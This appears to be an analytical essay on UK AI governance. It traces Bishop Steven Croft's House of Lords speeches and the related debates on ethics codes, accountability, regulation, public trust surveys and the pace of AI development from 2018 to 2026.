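Reid argued that society can hold people responsible because they understand their obligations and can suffer consequences, whereas punishing a machine means almost nothing. When something goes wrong, the owner, the supplier, the programmer and the chief executive can all blame one another.

Reid contrasted software with industries that keep an audit trail. A finance director and an auditor take professional responsibility for a company's accounts, and investigators can trace the materials in a building after a disaster. Most software comes with a disclaimer that it may not be fit for its purpose, and outsiders can rarely find out who wrote it, to what specification, or how it was tested. He wanted a chain of responsibility linking each stage to a named person, perhaps through a law modelled on the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.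 His speech exposed a gap in the five principles, which state how AI should behave but do not make anyone accountable when it behaves otherwise.

Kidron welcomed the committee's preference for existing law but wanted to know what it covered. A minister had already confirmed that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied to AI, and Kidron asked whether the Equality Act 2010 and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 did too. She also suggested a short law requiring courts to interpret existing legislation, as far as possible, to give people the same protection online and offline. She modelled this on section 3 of the Human Rights Act, which requires courts to read other laws compatibly with human rights where possible.

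Kidron also objected on practical grounds that technology companies held the data that would show how their services affected children, including complaints from children below the minimum age, and resisted sharing it. Existing regulators cannot enforce the law against harms they don't know about. She asked whether the Government should compel companies to give licensed researchers access to the data where the public interest was overwhelming.

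Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, who closed for the Labour opposition, supported the code and criticised the Government for doing little about it. He thought a clear statement of what was expected would give British companies a competitive advantage. Ministers had replied that "high level themes" were emerging on the ethical use of data, some of which appeared in the committee's report. According to the debate text at Parallel Parliament, Stevenson said the Government claimed to broadly accept the report's principles but had given "very few examples of actions" to deliver them. He also asked who would review the policy and learn from the results, and found no answer in the Government's plans.

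### Lord Henley's reply

Henley mentioned the five principles in passing but did not affirm them. He then organised his speech around the recommendations on data, skills, research and the uptake of AI from an earlier review that the Government had commissioned. He named Croft among the speakers who had raised ethics and referred them to the CDEI, which would publish its strategy the following spring and advise ministers on gaps in regulation. He did not respond to Croft's motto, to Kidron's questions about the two Acts, or to Grender, who had asked directly whether the Government would consider an ethical code.

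Henley's silence left Croft without the public commitment he had asked for that afternoon, though it was not a refusal, given what ministers had already written about the report's principles. Henley rated the Government's written response "five or six out of 10", or perhaps a little more.

He also warned against regulating too soon. He said that when the motor car arrived, governments made a man with a red flag walk in front of it, but rapidly realised that this was holding the industry back. The change took longer than he suggested. Parliament imposed the rule on steam-powered road vehicles in 1865, and someone still had to walk ahead of a motor car until 1896. The example is a better argument against a bad rule than against rules in general, since drivers later accepted licences, speed limits and insurance.

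The warning hardly applied to Croft's proposal, because he had asked for a code without legal force. Lord Freyberg had already quoted the philosopher Luciano Floridi on arguments of this kind. Floridi said people claimed that regulation could not keep up with technology and also that it would destroy innovation, but that both claims could not logically be true.

### UK law at the end of 2026

By early December 2026 the UK still had no general AI law. It relied on data protection, equality, consumer and online safety law, which specialist regulators applied in their own fields. This was close to what the committee had recommended in 2018, but several of its members no longer thought it was enough.

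In a Lords debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026), Lord Holmes of Richmond, another former committee member, called for a cross-sector AI Bill. He said that employers' AI systems were rejecting young job applicants who did not know that AI was involved and would have little redress even if they knew. Clement-Jones, whose committee had thought blanket regulation inappropriate, complained that the Government had abandoned a manifesto commitment without explanation. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, recalled that ministers had promised in the 2024 King's Speech to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models.

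Not everyone in the debate wanted a Bill. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, feared that more regulation would give large companies that could afford compliance departments an advantage over smaller rivals. Lord Harper supported a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles, without creating a new AI regulator. His proposal would have given legal force to a list like the committee's, which had none.

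When Harper pressed Baroness Lloyd on why the Government had changed course, she said that AI had too many uses for a single approach and that regulators understood the risks in their own sectors. In January the Government had asked 19 of them for plans to enable safe innovation with AI. Holmes then asked what happened in fields with no competent regulator. Kidron had raised a version of this problem eight years earlier, and promises of better coordination do not solve it.

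Pressure grew in the autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, devoted a chapter to problems with existing protections, including uncertain liability and the lack of an effective remedy. Two days later, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson as saying ministers "should not assume" that the existing framework would always be enough.

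The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less encouraging. He told an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in the UK. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating this. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material may face a civil claim from its owners, but the law does not forbid training with permission. Copyright law also protects the owners of the material and does not help someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a job.

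In October the Government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). These legal powers would go much further than a voluntary code.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that the Bill did not fully address the wider challenges of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he still wanted countries to agree common principles before the UK passed further laws. His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses of AI. He hoped the G20 would agree it in November 2027 but accepted that governments might have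 to start on safeguards sooner. The Government had set no timetable for an AI Bill.

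## Public debate, trust and the pace of development

Croft also asked for a wide public debate about AI, with a stronger voice for civil society. He argued that companies were using AI faster than the public noticed, often covertly, and that people who discover this late may feel deceived, stop trusting the technology and refuse uses of it that would help them. A government that wants the benefits of AI should therefore involve people early.

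Croft did not state the step about late discovery, though his image of a loyalty card that secretly collects data implies it. He linked trust to benefits only in the Hansard version. In the Diocese of Oxford's blog text, he called a disruption of public trust dangerous without saying what it would put at risk. Clement-Jones had told the House that an ethical approach would help the public to trust AI and also prepare them to "challenge its misuse". Those aims can conflict, because people who learn more about a technology sometimes have good reason to trust it less.

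### Genetically modified food and the Warnock inquiry

About half an hour before Croft spoke, Lord Holmes warned that unless everyone understood AI and felt part of it, it was "likely to be the latest GM in our society", according to the debate text at Parallel Parliament. He meant genetically modified food, which British supermarkets largely abandoned around 1999 after a public backlash. As a successful precedent, he cited the inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. Holmes thought it had succeeded because the public took part and understood who would benefit and what the risks were.

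Warnock's committee also recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on growing embryos for research, and Parliament put both into law in 1990. The example therefore supports debate followed by legislation, which is more than Croft asked for in 2018. Warnock had an easier task, since only a few clinics and laboratories worked with human embryos, whereas AI was already in people's phones.

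The history of GM food also complicates the trust argument. The Government held a national debate, GM Nation?, in 2003, after shops had already rejected the products. Its organisers found that attitudes hardened as people learned more. This supports Croft's view that debate should come early, but it also shows that debate does not always lead to acceptance.

### Trust and use in British surveys

Croft's claim that the public was unaware of AI is no longer true in general, but it still holds for the hidden uses that worried him most. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were at least aware of AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 61% of respondents had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but only 24% knew that AI could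 assess how likely someone was to repay a loan.

Public concern about AI has grown in the UK. The share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose slightly, from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found a larger shift in the same direction, with the share of Britons who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks falling from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

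Use of AI has also grown. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 40% of the public had used a large language model at some point. About a year later, DSIT found that 56% had, in the previous three months, used AI that produces human-like text or speech. The questions differ, but DSIT's figure was higher even though its question covered a much shorter period.

Half of Britons told Ipsos that they used AI tools they did not fully trust, and 74% did not trust the results enough to use them unchecked. This counts against the simple version of Croft's argument, that people who lose trust in the technology stop using it. Some have little choice, and 70% of respondents to the King's College London survey said that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. High use is therefore poor evidence of consent, but it also gives a minister interested only in take-up less reason to worry about trust than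 Croft suggested.

Distrust does limit some people's use of AI. The same researchers found that 42% deliberately limited their use, most often because of worries about privacy, security and compliance. In a poll by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants faster adoption, lack of trust was the biggest barrier, cited by 38%, according to the technology news site DIGIT. But when DSIT asked people why they did not use generative AI, the most common answer, at 44%, was that they preferred to do things without it. That preference is not necessarily distrust, and a national debate might not change it.

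Trust matters more when a whole programme depends on public consent. Lord McNally, a former data protection minister, gave an example in a 2022 debate that Church in Parliament reproduces. In about 2010, an adviser urged the Government to release health service data to help create new industries and perhaps cures. A Daily Mail campaign stopped the idea before ministers had time to consider it. Public services still face this risk. Horton (2025) reported in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* that only 40% of adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all.

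Some evidence suggests that discussion helps in such cases. TechRound described workshops by Nesta on Magic Notes, an AI tool for social care. After discussing and testing it, 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. But they were judging one tool with a clear purpose, and only 13% had been satisfied with the existing process. People in a national debate about AI as a whole would have no such obvious problem to solve.

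Using AI more may not build trust. More than half of people with no direct experience of AI regarded it as a risk, compared with a quarter of regular users, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. That could be because experience reassures people, or because people who dislike AI avoid it. Figures from King’s College London fit the second explanation better, since Generation Z used AI more regularly than older groups but was also more likely to limit its use and to see more risks than benefits.

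The surveys more clearly support Croft's request for a stronger civil society. DSIT found that 75% of adults trusted health charities to give accurate information about science and technology and 75% trusted university scientists, but only 38% trusted ministers or MPs. A debate led by government alone would rely on the least trusted of these groups. The public wanted legislation as well as debate, with 80% agreeing that it was needed to make AI safer.

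### What it means to be human

Croft wanted part of this debate to be about "what it means to be human in the age of artificial intelligence". In the speech he tied privacy and education to human flourishing, and on his blog he directed readers to "How to be Human", an address he had given to his diocesan synod, the local church assembly. He was more explicit in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Bishop Steven Croft On Keeping Humanity at the Centre of New Technology* (2021), where he said that technology changes how people relate to one another and "that relationship is at the heart of our humanity". On this view, the debate is about which parts of life people should keep for one another even when a machine could take them over.

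In 2022 Croft told the Lords that even the best AI came nowhere near the complexity and wonder of the human mind. This is a weak basis for human dignity, because it gets weaker as AI improves. By June 2026 he had a better one, which does not depend on people outperforming machines. In Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI in society* (2026), he says that men and women are made in the image of God and objects to reducing them to consumers or "units of production".

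Different views of what it means to be human lead to different policies, even though a minister cannot legislate on the question itself. If work is only a source of income, a government could let AI replace jobs and pay people instead. Croft quoted Pope Leo's view that work is "a normal path toward maturity, development and personal fulfilment", and on that view the payments would not make up for the loss. So he wanted investment in entry-level jobs and more humanity in recruitment. Even an accurate computer system would not satisfy someone who thinks applicants deserve a hearing from another person. He also called for new public institutions, comparing them to the BBC, which the country had founded a century earlier in response to broadcasting. In 2018 he had not offered ministers such concrete choices.

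The trust argument does not depend on Christian premises, and although Croft's view of human dignity does, others can reach similar conclusions without them. Clement-Jones, speaking "as a liberal humanist", praised Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* for insisting that nobody can be reduced to productivity or data. He said he would put this in terms of liberal rights, but "the substance is identical".

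That is true of job applicants and workers, but it may not be true in every case. If an adult prefers an AI companion to human company, a liberal might defend the choice as a right, while someone who considers human relationships central to humanity might want the state to discourage it. In his final speech, Croft appealed to values "rooted in centuries of Christian faith and practice", which a humanist would find harder to endorse than the five principles.

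### Mending and precaution

Facebook's early motto was "move fast and break things", and Stephen Cave had objected to the damage it caused. Croft's "move fast and mend things" meant repairing the damage without slowing down. This suited a government that wanted rapid growth and a reputation for ethics. It works well enough for some harms; for example, a bank that wrongly refuses a loan can apologise and reconsider.

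Other harms have no such remedy. Nobody can make leaked medical records private again, and countries rarely rerun an election because voters were deceived. Somebody also has to notice the damage before it can be repaired, which is difficult when companies collect data covertly.

Even reversible harms can build up if they are repaired too slowly. Suppose a company replaces its product every six months, and a regulator needs two years to identify a fault and get it fixed. By the time the regulator has dealt with the original version, the company is releasing its fourth replacement. Faster releases make the backlog longer unless the regulator speeds up too.

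On 25 May 2022, Croft said that the use of AI was still mostly ahead of public understanding, and he judged the Government weakest on educating the public. He was also firmer about regulation than in 2018. According to Church in Parliament, he said that a fair distribution of AI's wealth and power "simply will not happen without national and international regulation and investment".

On 24 July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Croft went further and asked ministers to reaffirm the precautionary principle, because he thought the "unrestrained development of technology" needed a counterweight. Under that principle, governments should act against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for conclusive proof. This reverses the order in his motto by putting protection before damage. Lord St John gave a reason for the change in the same debate. He said Facebook had taken four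 and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT had taken two months (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on development of advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). If a product spreads that fast, a regulator has little chance to mend it before most people are using it.

The principle does not settle how cautious to be, because delay can also cause serious harm. Croft did not say how he would weigh that harm against the risks of going ahead. He also asked how the Government would involve civil society. Viscount Camrose, the minister, replied that more than 300 people had attended round tables and workshops and more than 400 stakeholders had sent written evidence. That was a reasonable consultation on a policy paper, but far smaller than the debate across society that Croft wanted.

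### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation after 2018

The CDEI, on whose board Croft had served, was supposed to help close this gap. He had hoped it would oversee and co-ordinate work across different sectors and bring the public and civil society together with technologists. In 2022 he said that no robust co-ordinating body yet existed. A year later he told the Lords that the Centre had "began well", but that ministers had never given it an independent legal footing and it had become less central to their thinking.

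Because the Centre had no statute behind it, ministers could change it without asking Parliament. In February 2024 the Government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, replacing "ethics" with "adoption" in the title. The Centre had published the third round of its yearly survey of public opinion as CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*. By December 2024 the unit, inside DSIT, was running the survey, according to *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024). The unit went on measuring public concern, which is useful but gives the public no say in decisions.

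The Government abolished DSIT in July 2026, and peers questioned ministers about it on 21 July, as Westminster Brief's *Lord Clement-Jones* records. Two days later, Holmes complained in *Digital and Technology Policy* that the same group would now be responsible for both testing AI and increasing its use across government.

### Croft's final speech and the case for brakes

Croft gave his last speech in that same debate, which Baroness Kidron had called on technology and national sovereignty. He spoke on Thursday 23 July, although the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop Steven urged governments to regulate artificial intelligence* dates the speech to 24 July. Lords Whips (2026) listed him among the speakers for the 23rd. The House then rose for the summer, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026), so there was no Lords debate on the 24th. The diocese's transcript, which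 includes Hansard's column numbers, also dates the speech to "last Thursday".

In 2018 Croft had proposed public debate as a way to help people keep up with AI, but by 2026 he thought the debate was falling behind too. According to the Diocese of Oxford's transcript, he said there was "simply no time for public trust and confidence to grow", and too little time for new jobs to replace old ones or for councils and governments to prepare. He blamed commercial pressure from investors, who needed large returns quickly on the huge sums they had spent on AI. "Where are the brakes on AI development globally?" he asked. He thought they could come only from nations asserting their individual sovereignty and from nations acting together, and he asked the Minister what the Government was doing about each.

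The surveys suggest that time alone would not build trust, since Britons have had more than three years to get used to chatbots and have become more worried. A slowdown would help only if somebody used the extra time to test systems, pass laws or involve the public. Croft wanted the UK to use it to set a clear standard of sovereignty for judging each new development and investment.

The UK has limited power to slow AI development alone. The House of Lords Library (2026) noted that 44 of the 50 companies on the Forbes list of promising private AI firms were based in the United States, and only one in the UK. British ministers can decide what hospitals buy, but they cannot order a laboratory in California to train its models more slowly. The US government has more leverage, and had temporarily placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those controls show that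 a state can restrain leading developers within its jurisdiction, and that British access to AI can depend on an American decision. Holmes argued that no country, not even the United States or China, had complete technological sovereignty, and that the Government should decide which dependencies it would tolerate.

Joint action would reduce the risk that development moves elsewhere, but it needs the agreement of the countries where the leading companies are based. The long talks on autonomous weapons show how hard such agreement is to reach. The Manchester Compact that Andy Burnham later proposed would cover oversight and testing, not the speed of development.

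Opponents of a slowdown can point to what people would lose by waiting. Lord Markham told the Lords in June 2026 that AI might "democratise expertise" as the printing press had democratised knowledge. In 2018, Lord Kakkar had cited an AI system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital that read retinal scans so that doctors could treat disease earlier. If a slowdown delayed a tool like that by a year, some patients could lose sight that treatment would have saved. A country that slowed down alone might also lose income and influence while its rivals carried on.

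Croft answered that excessive speed could undermine the benefits of AI. Whether he was right depends on what is delaying those benefits. Slower development harms patients if hospitals are waiting for more capable AI, but hospitals might lose little from a pause in building more powerful models if they are waiting for trained staff, usable data and public consent. Croft asked for "a manageable pace" but did not say which kinds of AI should slow down, or how a government would know when the pace had become manageable. A government could approve an eye-scanning tool quickly while holding back a new general-purpose model until independent testers had finished evaluating it.
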